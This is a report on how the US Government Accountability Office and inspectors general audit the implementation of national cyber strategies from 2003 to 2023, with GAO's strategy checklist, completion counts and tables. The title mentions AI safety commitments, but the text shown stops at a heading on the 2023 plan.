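# Are National Technology Security Strategies Carried Out? What Government Audits Show, and What They Imply for AI Safety Commitments

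## What is a national strategy, and who checks that it is carried out?

A national strategy is a document in which a government states its goals for a problem that several agencies must handle together. The United States has written strategies on terrorism, pandemics, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, among other subjects. The White House usually publishes the strategy, and departments such as Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security must carry it out in addition to their existing work.

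Two kinds of public auditor check whether agencies carry out a national strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and inspectors general work inside the agencies. Readers need to know what kind of obligation an agency was under to interpret the auditors' findings, because missing a date in a plan is much less serious than breaking a law.

### Which documents bind whom

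A strategy does not bind anyone by itself. A companion document, the implementation plan, turns its goals into tasks. Ideally, each task has a lead agency, which is answerable for work that several agencies share, and a milestone, which is a dated step that can be checked. The plan can come much later than the strategy. The White House published a National Cyber Strategy in September 2018, and staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, issued a plan of 191 activities nine months later, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020).

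Auditors have little to check until a plan exists. The current cyber strategy came out on 6 March 2026. The head of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that Congress created to lead national cyber strategy, had said an action plan would accompany the strategy. Five days after the strategy's release, the Congressional Research Service, in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), found no sign that the plan had been released.

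Three other kinds of document have legal force: executive orders, statutes, and guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues binding instructions to agencies.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Usually the White House | Nobody, in law | The next administration, often just by publishing its own |
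| Implementation plan | White House staff or a lead agency | Agencies, by presidential direction and not by law | The office that wrote it, or its successor |
| Executive order | The president | Executive branch agencies | Any later president, with a signature |
| OMB guidance | OMB | Executive branch agencies | OMB |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Agencies, and whatever companies, states or people it covers | Congress, or a court that strikes it down |

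An executive order must be based on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. It applies to private companies only indirectly, for example through the terms of government contracts. A president also can't pay for new work by signing an order, because only Congress appropriates money. Congress can create a duty in one law and fail to fund it in another, which leaves the agency with an unfunded mandate, a task without identified money or staff.

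These documents often come in layers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), for example, requires agencies to have policies and procedures that reduce the risks to their computer systems at reasonable cost. OMB then issues guidance on how to comply, and each agency writes its own rules.

A legal requirement doesn't guarantee that agencies will carry it out. In 2026 GAO looked at how four agencies were meeting new requirements to review progress towards their strategic goals. OMB had already issued guidance on the requirements, but none of the four agencies had fully implemented them. Homeland Security and the Treasury had written procedures that covered most of the requirements, while the State Department and the General Services Administration had written none. The State Department would not confirm that it planned to hold a review.

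### Who the auditors are

Congress set up GAO in 1921, when federal finances were in disarray after the First World War. It is an independent, nonpartisan agency in the legislative branch, so the president does not direct its work. Today it mostly examines whether programmes work, and only part of its output is ordinary accounting. In the 2025 fiscal year it issued 671 products and made 1,833 new recommendations, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report 2025*.

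A GAO audit can start because Congress requires it, a committee or member requests it, or GAO's head, the Comptroller General, decides to do it. Under its rules for dealing with Congress, GAO prioritizes legal mandates, then requests from congressional and committee leaders, then requests from individual members. It keeps only a limited share of its resources for work that the Comptroller General initiates. The subjects of its audits therefore mostly reflect Congress's concerns at the time.

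According to GAO's *Reports & Testimonies*, GAO then notifies the agency, holds an opening meeting and spends about three months designing the audit. Its staff collect documents, interview officials, inspect things in person where that helps, and run their own analyses. Agencies must hand over the records GAO requires, and GAO can go to court if they refuse. Before publication, the agency generally gets 7 to 30 days to comment on a draft, and GAO prints any disagreement alongside its findings. A member of Congress who requested the report can delay its public release for up to 30 days.

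GAO spent almost two years on its 2020 cyber audit, after members of Congress asked whether the country had a cohesive cyber strategy. It identified 23 federal bodies involved in national cybersecurity, sent each a list of the activities that the 2019 plan assigned to it, and asked what it had done about them. It also compared the strategy and the plan with the six desirable characteristics, the checklist it has applied to national strategies since 2004. GAO recommended that the National Security Council update the documents with goals, performance measures and resource information, and the Council neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO also suggested that Congress consider a law creating a White House cyber leader with real authority. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director within months.

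GAO cannot order an agency to act. The law gives an agency 180 days to tell GAO and the relevant congressional committees in writing what it has done, or plans to do, about each recommendation (GAO 2019). An agency can comply by explaining why it intends to do nothing. Any further pressure has to come from Congress, the press or the agency's own leadership.

Inspectors general do similar work within a single agency, and the law protects their independence from the officials they audit. They cover less of the government than GAO but review the same systems more often. FISMA, for instance, requires an independent evaluation of each agency's information security every year, which the inspector general normally conducts or hires a firm to conduct.

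An acting head has run GAO since December 2025, when Comptroller General Gene Dodaro finished his 15-year term. The law calls for a bipartisan panel to recommend at least three candidates to the president, but Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, reported in November 2026 that this process had failed. President Trump then chose Eric Ueland, a deputy at OMB (Heckman, 2026, *Trump taps OMB deputy to lead GAO amid rushed selection process*). GAO audits OMB, which led or co-led 18 activities in the 2019 cyber plan. By 1 December 2026 a Senate committee had advanced the nomination, but one Republican senator was keeping it out of a group vote on the Senate floor (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*).

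The inspectors general have lost more. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them (Newhouse 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024, and the offices are producing fewer reports (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). A thin audit record from 2025 onwards may therefore mean that fewer people were doing audits.

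### What the labels on a recommendation mean

GAO follows up on its recommendations and assigns each of them one of three labels, which it defined in a 2009 account of its recommendations to the Defense Department. "Open" means that the agency has not acted but still might, plans to act, or has done only part of what GAO asked. "Closed, implemented" means that the agency did what GAO asked or met the intent of the recommendation in another way. "Closed, not implemented" means that the agency has said it won't act or that events have made the recommendation pointless.

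These labels are easy to misread. A recommendation is open from the day GAO publishes it, so an open one may be a month old or ten years old, and only the older one is evidence of neglect. A closed recommendation may be one that the agency refused to carry out. GAO's *Government Performance* (2025), Dodaro's last testimony to Congress, counted 4,441 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, of which 3,848 (87 per cent) were "implemented or closed", including an unstated number that GAO gave up on. GAO's annual report, using figures from August 2025, put the share that agencies had implemented at about 84 per cent.

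Across all subjects, agencies implement about three quarters of GAO's recommendations within four years, according to GAO's *Recommendations*. That rate is respectable, but it covers advice from auditors, often quite narrow advice that the agency has seen in draft. It does not measure the share of strategy tasks that agencies finish.

GAO also marks some recommendations as priorities and writes to agency heads about them. Dodaro sent ONCD such a letter in 2025, and the open recommendations in it included those on the national cyber strategy.

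### Four things "carried out" can mean

When an official and an auditor disagree about whether a government kept a promise, they often mean different things by the same words. An invented example shows the difference.

Suppose a strategy promises to end federal logins that rely on a password alone. The implementation plan names one department as the lead and sets it a milestone, which is to publish by 30 June a standard for logging in with a physical security key.

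The department publishes the standard on 28 June. The White House can then truthfully mark the task as complete, although no federal employee has yet changed how they log in.

A year later, 15 of 24 agencies have given keys to most of their staff. Four have bought keys but not handed them out, and five are waiting for money. Adoption, meaning that agencies have changed their practice, is about two thirds complete. An auditor can't learn this from the standard and has to ask every agency or test its systems.

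To judge effect, an auditor asks whether the keys reduced risk. The auditor wants an outcome measure, a number that tracks the problem itself, such as the yearly count of break-ins that began with a stolen password. Even a good measure can be misleading, because attackers may switch to another way in, and an agency that gets better at detecting break-ins will report more of them even as it becomes safer.

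Then a new president takes office and cancels the order behind the programme. If agencies keep replacing lost keys and issuing them to new staff, the change has durability, meaning it has outlasted the government that ordered it. If they let the supply contract run out, the commitment has lapsed, even if no one announced it.

Success in one sense doesn't require success in the others. For example, some agencies might have bought keys years before the standard existed, and a standard that came out eight months late might still prevent many break-ins.

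The gap between completion and adoption has caused problems. In a 2017 audit, GAO recommended that the Defense Department change its criteria for closing tasks under its cyber strategy so that it closed only those it had implemented, and that it recheck the tasks it had already marked complete. The department agreed only in part, replying that its process was already robust. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented.

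Durability is even harder to judge, because a new government may drop a programme but keep its aim. The Congressional Research Service observed that the 2026 strategy seeks several of the same improvements to federal networks as the Biden administration did, although President Trump had rescinded some of the earlier efforts to achieve them. An auditor could fairly record that those earlier commitments had lapsed but that the government still had the same goal.

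### Why cybersecurity is the main case

Many national strategies get one audit or none, but GAO keeps returning to cybersecurity. Since 1990 GAO has kept a High-Risk List, now with 38 entries, of areas of government that are seriously vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement or that need transformation. It added federal information security in 1997 and has kept it on the list ever since. It widened the entry in 2003 to cover the computer systems behind critical infrastructure such as power and banking, and in 2015 to cover the privacy of personal data.

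Over the same period, the White House has published several cyber strategies, including in 2003, 2018, 2023 and 2026, and has made many of the same promises each time. GAO has repeatedly checked whether those promises were carried out, so one can follow a single kind of commitment through several presidents of both parties, which few other fields of technology policy allow.

Choosing cybersecurity probably makes strategies look less effective than they are on average. An area stays on the High-Risk List for 29 years because things keep going wrong there, and cybersecurity, unlike most government programmes, has opponents who adapt to every improvement. There is less reason to expect a bias in how many tasks are completed, since publishing a standard by 30 June is about as hard in one field as in another.

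On 18 November 2026, GAO published an audit of how agencies are moving to zero trust, a security design in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network. GAO made 40 recommendations, and all of them are open.

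## How does GAO judge a national strategy?

Randall Yim, a GAO managing director, presented the checklist of six desirable characteristics to a House subcommittee on 3 February 2004, in testimony titled *Combating Terrorism* (GAO 2004). GAO still uses it, for instance in *Quantum Computing* (GAO 2026), an audit of the federal quantum technology strategy.

### Where the checklist came from

Between July 2002 and February 2003, the Bush administration published seven national strategies on terrorism and homeland security, covering subjects from money laundering to weapons of mass destruction. The subcommittee asked GAO what an effective national strategy should contain and whether these seven did.

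GAO found no agreed answer to the first question. Laws set out the contents of only two of the seven strategies, the National Security Strategy and the money laundering strategy, and the two laws differed. The White House is not legally required to follow the checklist, although Congress sometimes writes similar items into a statute, as it did when it required goals, priorities and metrics for the quantum programme.

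GAO therefore wrote its own list. It drew on those two laws, on the rules for other strategies such as the National Drug Control Strategy, and on the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires agencies to write strategic plans. Its staff also read OMB guidance, the literature on strategic planning, earlier GAO reports, the findings of three commissions that Congress had set up, and work by research organisations such as RAND and Brookings. They kept the items that laws or executive guidance supported and that other sources cited often, and arranged them in order from conception to implementation. GAO said the selection involved judgment and the list might evolve.

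GAO's checklist reflects what planners thought a strategy should contain. GAO did not compare strategies that agencies had carried out with strategies they had abandoned, so the checklist is based on expert agreement rather than evidence about what gets a strategy carried out.

### The six characteristics

| Characteristic | What GAO looks for | Elements GAO lists |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Why the government wrote the strategy, what it covers and how the drafters worked | Purpose; comparison with other national strategies; main functions or activities covered; guiding principles; what prompted it, such as a law or an event; drafting process; definitions of key terms |
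| Problem definition and risk assessment | The problems and threats at issue | The problems, their causes and setting; an analysis of threats and vulnerabilities; the quality of the data, including unknowns |
| Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures | What the government wants to achieve, by what steps, and how it will know | The desired end-state; a hierarchy of goals and objectives; specific activities; priorities, milestones and outcome measures; specific performance measures; a process for monitoring progress; limits of the indicators |
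| Resources, investments and risk management | What the strategy will cost, who pays and where money should go first | Resources and investments; their types, such as money, staff and technology; their sources; economic principles such as weighing costs against benefits; ways of allocating money, such as grants; tools of government; fiscal discipline; links to the budget; risk management principles |
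| Organisational roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who does the work and how they coordinate | Roles of federal agencies; roles of states, companies and other countries; who leads, supports or partners; a framework for accountability; possible reorganisation; processes for coordination; how to resolve conflicts |
| Integration and implementation | How the strategy fits with other strategies and with the plans of those who must act | Links to other national strategies; links to agencies' own plans; details of specific federal, state, local or private plans; guidance on implementation; details of subordinate plans, such as those for staffing |

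A hierarchy of goals runs from general to specific. In the 2002 homeland security strategy, for example, one goal was to recover from terrorist attacks, one objective under that goal was emergency preparedness, and one activity under that objective was preparing for chemical, biological and nuclear decontamination.

"Tools of government" are ways of getting other people to act, such as regulations, tax incentives and technical standards. They matter because, as GAO pointed out, the federal government does not control many of the organisations and resources these strategies depend on.

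GAO's list covers three common explanations for why tasks lapse. Missing milestones fall under goals, missing money under resources, and unclear leadership under roles.

### How the scoring works

GAO's staff first summarised each strategy's goals, objectives and activities. They then read each text closely against the six characteristics and recorded their findings in grids so they could compare the strategies. From the grids they made a one-page summary and gave each strategy one of three ratings on each characteristic. Team members independently checked the grids at every stage, and GAO colleagues who knew the strategies from earlier audits checked the summary. For the 2026 quantum audit, two analysts did the grading, a third verified the evidence, and all three had to agree.

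GAO defined the verdicts as follows:

- "Addresses": the text explicitly cites all the elements of the characteristic, even if it lacks detail.
- "Partially addresses": the text explicitly cites some of the elements but not all.
- "Does not address": the text cites none of them, or touches on them only vaguely.

The top verdict is therefore about coverage. A strategy could earn it with a sentence or two on each element.

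GAO also seems to have applied the rule more loosely than its wording suggests. It described the listed elements as examples, so it is unclear what "all" means. It gave the strategy for combating terrorism the top verdict on problem definition and risk assessment, but did not include it among the three strategies that discussed the importance of assessing risk. It gave the homeland security strategy the top verdict on roles, but found that none of the seven strategies defined an overarching accountability framework, one of the listed elements.

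### How the seven strategies scored

In this table, "full" stands for "addresses", "part" for "partially addresses" and "none" for "does not address".

| Strategy | Purpose | Problem and risk | Goals and measures | Resources | Roles | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | none | none | part | none | none | none |
| Homeland security | full | full | part | part | full | part |
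| Combating terrorism | part | full | part | none | part | part |
| Weapons of mass destruction | none | none | part | none | part | part |
| Physical infrastructure | full | full | part | part | part | part |
| Secure cyberspace | part | full | part | part | part | part |
| Money laundering | part | part | part | part | part | part |

No strategy covered all the elements on goals, on resources or on integration. Of the 42 verdicts, 26 are "partially addresses", which can mean that a strategy lacks one element or that it has only one. The grid is therefore not very informative by itself, and GAO's written comments are more useful.

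None of the seven strategies included a cost estimate, either overall or for any single goal. Most lacked priorities, milestones and performance measures. Only the homeland security strategy had a priority order, which singled out four activities in the 2003 budget. The money laundering strategy set a few deadlines, including April 2003 for a study of how terrorist groups could raise money on the internet. But it listed more priorities than agencies could achieve in a reasonable time and did not rank them.

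### A worked example: the 2003 cyber strategy

The White House published *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003. GAO rated it "partially addresses" on goals and measures. That rating is a good one to check because anyone can compare it with the strategy's text.

An auditor first looks at how the strategy is structured. The White House organised it around five priorities, including a national response system for cyber attacks and an awareness and training programme. An appendix lists 47 numbered actions and recommendations under the five. Having both goals and specific activities counts in the strategy's favour.

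The auditor then looks for milestones. Under Action 2-6, the Department of Homeland Security is to work with an advisory council and private organisations on the best way to disclose vulnerabilities. The action has a lead agency and a recognisable task but no date, so nobody could show that the department was late. None of the 47 entries has a completion date. The closest is an instruction to the head of the White House science office to update a research agenda every year.

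Finally, the auditor looks for performance measures. *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* says that the federal government "will employ performance measures" to evaluate its programmes, but it does not specify any. Because the strategy has goals and activities but lacks milestones and measures, the rating must be "partially addresses". In 2004 GAO counted only the homeland security and money laundering strategies as stressing the importance of measurement. That is slightly harsh on the cyber strategy, which did promise measures, but a promise to choose them later would not have changed its rating.

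The missing measures were still a problem in 2011, when the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the department's cybersecurity office had no objective, quantifiable measures of its performance. The office could not efficiently track its progress on the actions in the 2003 strategy, according to GAO's 2013 report on national cyber strategy.

Many of the 47 entries aren't tasks for the federal government. The White House described the strategy's purpose as helping Americans secure the parts of cyberspace they own, operate or use. In the appendix, companies, universities and state governments "are encouraged" to do various things, and no auditor can hold them to it.

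GAO also rated the strategy "partially addresses" on resources and integration. The White House tied one action, extending a warning network to key government operations centres, to the 2003 budget, but it gave no cost for the strategy as a whole. It explained how the strategy related to the homeland security strategy, but it did not refer to President Clinton's 2000 cyber plan, which had milestones for ten programmes. GAO could not tell whether the 2003 strategy was supposed to replace that plan.

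### The objection that another document would not help

In 2013 the United States had no single document that defined its cyber strategy. White House officials told GAO that the strategy consisted of several documents and statements from different years, including the 2003 text. GAO's timeline listed ten strategy documents since 2000. GAO recommended that the White House write one overarching strategy that set milestones and performance measures, specified costs and roles, and explained how it related to the other documents.

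The National Security Staff, who advised the president, agreed that the government needed a more coherent strategy. But they thought that staying flexible and focusing on measurable improvements would do more good than "yet another strategy on top of existing strategies". GAO agreed that a new document would not help if it stood apart from the earlier ones. GAO wanted a strategy that integrated them, set milestones and measures, and made agencies accountable for results, and it did not believe the current approach did this.

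The White House had a point, since ten documents in twelve years had not added up to a strategy. But its alternative, focusing on measurable improvements, required measures, which were among the things GAO had found missing. In 2012 the White House had set one measurable target, for agencies to reach 95 per cent use of certain security capabilities by the end of 2014, and had announced the priorities behind it in a blog post. This supports a narrower version of the objection, that milestones and measures are worth having but needn't wait for a new strategy.

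Officials raised a related objection in the quantum audit, telling GAO that national objectives for quantum computing were impractical because the technology was too new, and that each agency would set its own. GAO answered that separate agency plans do not ensure that agencies understand the goals in the same way or that their work supports the national goals. Both positions are reasonable, and the checklist is not enough to decide between them for a young technology.

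### What a grade covers

GAO uses the checklist to grade strategy documents, not their implementation. It acknowledged this limit in 2004, when it called strategies starting points and wrote that "implementation is the key". A grade can therefore overstate or understate how well a strategy is carried out.

A strategy may get a low grade only because its details are in other documents. The classified version of the strategy on weapons of mass destruction described responsibilities in more detail than the public version GAO graded. In December 2003 President Bush issued two directives that supplied some of the priorities, milestones and assignments missing from the strategies. The National Security Strategy had the worst scores, but GAO thought it appropriate for that strategy to be less specific than the others. Some coordination may also go unrecorded. Officials told GAO that meetings kept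 the agencies working on quantum technology aligned, but they could not provide records of what the meetings had decided.

A high grade does not show that agencies carried out a strategy. The main quantum strategy document, from 2018, got full marks for its purpose and its definition of the problem. It also committed agencies to writing their own plans and the government to combining them into an overall plan, but neither the agency plans nor the overall plan was complete by August 2025. Only records of what agencies delivered can show whether they carry out better-graded strategies more often.

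The 2002 homeland security strategy fully met more of GAO's criteria than any of the other six strategies. It called for the new Department of Homeland Security to develop a comprehensive national plan to protect infrastructure, and a December 2003 directive gave the department a year to finish it. The National Infrastructure Protection Plan came out in June 2006, 18 months late.

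## What became of the cyber strategies written between 2009 and 2018?

Between 2009 and 2018 the White House produced a policy review with 24 recommendations, several narrower strategies, and a full national strategy with an implementation plan. GAO audited all of these, but it published a count of finished tasks only for the 2009 review. The implementation plan was far more detailed than the review, yet the public knows less about what agencies did with it.

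### The 2009 review and its 24 recommendations

In May 2009 the White House published the *Cyberspace Policy Review*, a review of federal cyber policy that President Obama had ordered in February. It contained 10 near-term and 14 mid-term recommendations, none with a date. Some asked for a single act, such as appointing an official to coordinate cyber policy. Others were very broad, such as expanding support for education programmes and research.

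GAO began checking on the recommendations in November 2009. It rated a recommendation "fully implemented" if agencies had put every part of it in place, "partially implemented" if they were at least developing one part, and "not implemented" if they were doing nothing about it. Eleven months later, GAO's *Cyberspace Policy* (2010) rated two recommendations as fully implemented, 22 as partially implemented and none as not implemented.

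The two recommendations that were fully carried out both called for appointments. The president named a Cybersecurity Coordinator in December 2009, and a privacy and civil liberties official joined the White House cyber staff at about the same time.

Agencies could earn the middle rating, "partially implemented," without doing much new work. One mid-term recommendation was to encourage university and industry laboratories to work together so that new research would be used quickly. The Defense Department had put $118 million into research with 25 universities since 2001, mostly before the review. Its officials told GAO that this work did not include the incentives for rapid adoption that the recommendation called for, but GAO still rated the recommendation as partially implemented. Agencies had not yet received specific tasks from the review, so much of the work GAO credited was already under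 way.

GAO also found that 16 of the 22 unfinished recommendations had no milestones or plans: four of the eight near-term ones and 12 of the 14 mid-term ones.

Agency officials gave GAO two reasons for the slow start. They had not been told who was responsible for what, which they blamed on a seven-month vacancy in the coordinator's post, and several mid-term recommendations were so broad that they would take years. The White House's Director for Cybersecurity accepted GAO's facts but thought the report gave the false impression that no progress was being made. He also rejected GAO's advice to assign roles for each recommendation, because many needed several agencies and a White House committee was already coordinating the work. GAO replied that agencies on that committee had said they had no assigned roles, which is strong evidence that the committee had not settled who would do what.

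### What "complete" meant in 2011

Seven months after GAO's audit, the administration reported much better results. The White House's May 2011 *FACT SHEET* on its cybersecurity accomplishments marked all ten near-term items "Complete", though its introduction said only that the administration had completed "or will shortly complete" them.

The table compares the eight near-term items that were unfinished in 2010 with what the White House counted as completing them. The dates are those agencies gave GAO in 2010.

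| Near-term item | Expected date | What the White House counted as completion |
|---|---|---|
| Make cybersecurity a management priority and set performance measures | November 2010 | A new programme of measures, and revised measures for agencies' annual security reports |
| Prepare an incident response plan | Late summer 2010 | A plan, tested in a national exercise and still under revision |
| Develop a framework for research | 2011 | A finished framework, not yet public |
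| Write a strategy for proving identity online | October 2010 | A strategy published in April 2011 |
| Update the 2003 national strategy | None | The 2003 strategy and the 2009 review, which officials judged "still relevant", with updates on two topics |
| Analyse legal questions and issue guidance on agencies' roles | None | A formal process for handling such questions, and a request to Congress for more powers |
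| Start a public awareness campaign | None | A national education initiative and a year-round campaign |
| Develop positions on international cyber policy | None | A finished international strategy, not yet public |

All four items with dates led to something that matches the recommendation, though the identity strategy came six months late. Two of the four undated items did too, since the awareness campaign was running and the White House released the international strategy later that month.

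The other two undated items are doubtful. The recommendation on legal questions called for "coherent unified policy guidance" on who was responsible for what, but the White House offered a process for producing guidance. The recommendation on strategy called for a new text for the president to approve, but no such text existed.

Nearly all of the ten near-term items called for an appointment or a document, so even completing every one would not show whether agencies had changed how they worked.

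GAO updated the record again in follow-up notes to its *Cyberspace Policy* (2010), which mention events as late as March 2014. The White House told GAO that agencies had implemented all ten near-term items and had "addressed" 12 of the review's 14 mid-term items, though they had not implemented all 12. The notes do not cover the other two or give the number of "addressed" items that agencies had not implemented.

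GAO had made two recommendations in 2010. The first was to assign roles. GAO found that the administration had done so for 14 of the 22 items, and it closed the recommendation as implemented because the White House had substantially met its intent. For instance, the Commerce Department had to set up an office to carry out the identity strategy, and the State Department had led the work on the international one. The second was to write milestones and plans for the 16 items that lacked them. GAO closed it as not implemented because it had received no evidence of milestones or plans for most of the 16.

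### Did the tasks without milestones lapse?

Several of the 16 items without milestones did not lapse. The White House reported the four near-term ones as done, and two of them were done even on a strict reading. GAO also reported that a majority of the 22 items, so at least 12, were closed. Only six of the 22 had milestones in 2010, so at least six of the closed items had none at that point.

This evidence is limited because the White House itself reported the completions, and GAO did not publish a second item-by-item check. GAO also said only that evidence of milestones was missing for a majority of the 16, so a few items may have acquired a plan after 2010. But the White House admitted that some mid-term items were unfinished, so it was not marking everything as done.

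The mid-term items fit the rule better. Nearly all of them lacked milestones, and every item the White House admitted was unfinished was a mid-term item. But the mid-term items were also the broadest and slowest, and they would probably have lagged even with dates. A list of 22 items is too short to separate the two explanations.

GAO said that missing roles and plans raise the risk of failure, but it did not claim that undated tasks always fail. The 2009 record is compatible with GAO's claim.

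The clearest effect of the missing milestones was to make the results harder to judge. Like the actions of 2003, the updated national strategy had no deadline, and nobody had defined what would count as one. Officials could therefore call it complete on the ground that the older documents still applied. An agency can do the same with any task that has no defined end, and an auditor who objects has no agreed standard to cite.

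### A decade of documents without an overarching strategy

In February 2013, GAO concluded that there was still no overarching cyber strategy that set out priority actions, assigned responsibility for them and gave agencies deadlines. It had read the main cyber documents issued since 2000, assembled two panels of experts, and surveyed the chief information officers of the 24 largest agencies. It rejected the White House's argument that the 2009 review was itself the updated strategy.

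The documents were not empty. They generally explained the problem and listed goals and activities. GAO found four elements missing from most or all of them:

- **Milestones and performance measures.** These appeared only in narrower documents, such as the identity strategy, which had benchmarks for three to five years and for ten years.
- **Costs and resources.** Some documents tied particular activities to the budget, but none estimated the cost of a whole strategy. The government's 2011 plan for cyber research named specific projects without explaining how officials had decided what to spend on them.
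- **Roles and responsibilities.** In 2010 OMB handed Homeland Security several oversight duties that the law gives to OMB. Both then sent agencies yearly reporting instructions under the same title but with different contents. In 2012 OMB told agencies to submit data for the first quarter, and Homeland Security told them they didn't have to.
- **Links to other strategies.** Priorities changed without explanation. A set of projects that President Bush launched in 2008 added the security of supply chains and left out recovery from attacks and international cooperation, both of which were in the 2003 strategy. In 2012 the White House picked three priorities and did not say how they related to earlier ones.

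Many of the experts told GAO that a lack of accountability was a root cause of slow progress. This is informed opinion, not measurement, but it fits the change in what GAO could audit. In 2010 GAO could rate each of 24 recommendations, but by 2013 it had ten documents to read and no current list of tasks to rate.

However, GAO judged the 2003 priorities to be similar to those of 2000, and the 2008 projects to be generally consistent with both. Agencies were therefore getting fairly steady directions, though from too many places. The lack of a single strategy probably did more harm to those checking the work than to those doing it, although the two sets of reporting instructions show that it could confuse the agencies too.

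GAO marked its 2013 recommendation for an overarching strategy "Closed – Implemented" because in October 2015 OMB issued a cyber strategy and implementation plan for civilian agencies, with milestones, funding sources, named roles and an explanation of how it related to other strategies. GAO based the label on the plan's contents and did not report in its note how many of the actions agencies finished.

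The plan also covered only the civilian part of the government, so despite its label, it did not give the country an overarching strategy in 2015. GAO later recalled that no current national cybersecurity strategy existed when it reviewed cyber policy again for a September 2018 report, so it examined other documents instead. Most of those did not clearly define the roles of the main agencies, one of the gaps GAO had found in 2013.

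### The 2018 strategy and its 191 activities

Later in September 2018, the White House published a new *National Cyber Strategy*. In the foreword, President Trump presented it as the first fully articulated cyber strategy in 15 years, passing over everything since 2003. A new president has reasons to belittle his predecessor's work, but GAO had reached much the same view.

From September 2018 to June 2019, National Security Council staff met agencies to agree on what each would do. The resulting implementation plan had 191 activities under the strategy's 42 priority actions, and every activity had a lead or co-lead. The Commerce Department led or co-led 49 and Homeland Security 48.

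The plan also sorted the activities into three tiers. The Council's cyber staff coordinated the 35 activities in the top tier. Lead agencies coordinated the 53 in the second tier, where the Council kept a "significant interest", a phrase its staff did not define when GAO asked. Lead agencies also handled the 103 in the third tier and reported to the Council periodically.

GAO scored the strategy and the plan together in its 2020 audit. The table shows the result alongside GAO's 2004 verdicts on the 2003 cyber strategy.

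| Characteristic | 2003 strategy | 2018 strategy with 2019 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Partially addresses | Addressed |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | Addresses | Did not fully address |
| Goals, activities and performance measures | Partially addresses | Did not fully address |
| Resources, investments and risk management | Partially addresses | Did not fully address |
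| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Partially addresses | Addressed |
| Integration and implementation | Partially addresses | Addressed |

The comparison is rough, because GAO graded the 2003 strategy alone and the 2018 strategy together with its plan. The 2018 strategy's lower mark on risk may only mean that GAO had become stricter. The strategy named hostile states and the challenges they posed, but GAO marked it down because it did not base any of this on an analysis of threats and vulnerabilities.

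GAO was lenient on other criteria. It gave full marks for purpose and methodology although neither document explained how it had been written, and GAO learned this from the Council's staff. It also gave full marks for roles because each activity had a lead. But GAO's main complaint in the same audit was that nobody clearly led the whole effort, because the White House had abolished the coordinator's post in May 2018.

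The gaps that GAO found were specific:

- The plan had no goals or timelines for 46 of the 191 activities. Among them were Homeland Security's work on a global capability to respond to cyber incidents, the development of security standards for election systems, and the Treasury's one-day exercises with financial firms.
- It had no information on resources for 160 activities, because agencies could skip that part if they expected to manage within their existing budgets.
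- It had no formal process for monitoring progress. Council staff said they checked in with agencies periodically.

One rule in the plan connected the first gap to the third. A lead agency could excuse itself from reporting on an activity if it decided that the work was ongoing and had no discrete goals or measures.

The Council's spokesman, John Ullyot, defended the existing structure to the press, saying it kept the country's response relevant as the cyber environment changed from day to day and week to week. He added that the Council's senior director for cybersecurity was responsible for coordination, Sean Lyngaas reported in CyberScoop's *GAO criticizes rollout of two key Trump administration cyber initiatives*.

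Officials who change a plan every few weeks need to know where each part of it stands. A fast-changing threat is therefore a weak reason for having no way to track goals and dates, though it is a good reason to revise them often. The Council had set goals and timelines for 145 activities, so it did not regard setting them as impossible.

### How many of the 191 did agencies finish?

There is no public count. The White House never published the plan, although every agency with a role in it received a copy. GAO's auditors could look at it but, at the Council's request, did not take a copy. They transcribed parts of it by hand, including each activity's title, the responsible agencies, and any goals and timelines.

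Some of the information must exist, because the plan sometimes recorded that an activity was complete, and Council staff told GAO that agencies sent them updates on progress and obstacles. GAO also got answers from the 23 federal bodies it questioned about their activities, but it didn't publish a tally of the answers. Its report describes agencies' cyber work in general, and some of that work is older than the strategy. Homeland Security, for example, had been issuing binding security directives to civilian agencies since 2015.

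GAO's recommendation to update the strategy is still open and marked "Partially Addressed". GAO credits the progress to the 2023 strategy that replaced the 2018 one, and its follow-up note does not cover what happened to the 191 activities.

In 2020 the Washington think tank Third Way used public sources to examine whether the part of the strategy on cybercrime had been carried out. *Where Are We Now?* counted at least 20 policy actions by five federal bodies since 2018, leaving out sanctions and indictments. One was a meeting on ransomware that the FBI held with insurers and other companies in September 2019. Third Way presumed that the strategy had prompted most of the 20 actions. Without the plan, it couldn't check this or tell whether the 20 were most of the cybercrime activities agencies had promised or a small part of them.

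They also found that neither the strategy nor the agencies' own plans had measures that would show whether cybercrime was falling. Homeland Security's target for training law enforcement personnel was ".5", and the researchers could not tell what that meant.

Without the missing count, it is unclear how much of the plan agencies carried out. They may have finished most of the 191 activities, since they had 19 months between the plan's completion and the change of president in January 2021, and much of the plan was probably work they would have done anyway. It is just as possible that many activities lapsed once the officials who had negotiated them left.

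The 2019 plan could have been a nearly ideal test of whether milestones matter. It had 145 activities with goals and timelines and 46 without, all from the same White House in the same year and all with a named lead. The two groups surely differed in other ways, since it is hard to set timelines for ongoing work, but comparing their completion rates would still have been far more informative than the 22 items from 2010. That comparison requires a list of the activities agencies finished, which the White House has never released.

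## What became of the 2023 cyber strategy and its dated plan?

The Biden administration released a new National Cybersecurity Strategy in March 2023 and an implementation plan four months later. The plan publicly listed what each agency had promised and by when, whereas the previous administration had kept its list private. This makes the 2023 plan the best available test of whether naming responsible agencies and setting deadlines helps get a strategy carried out.

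### The plan and its second version

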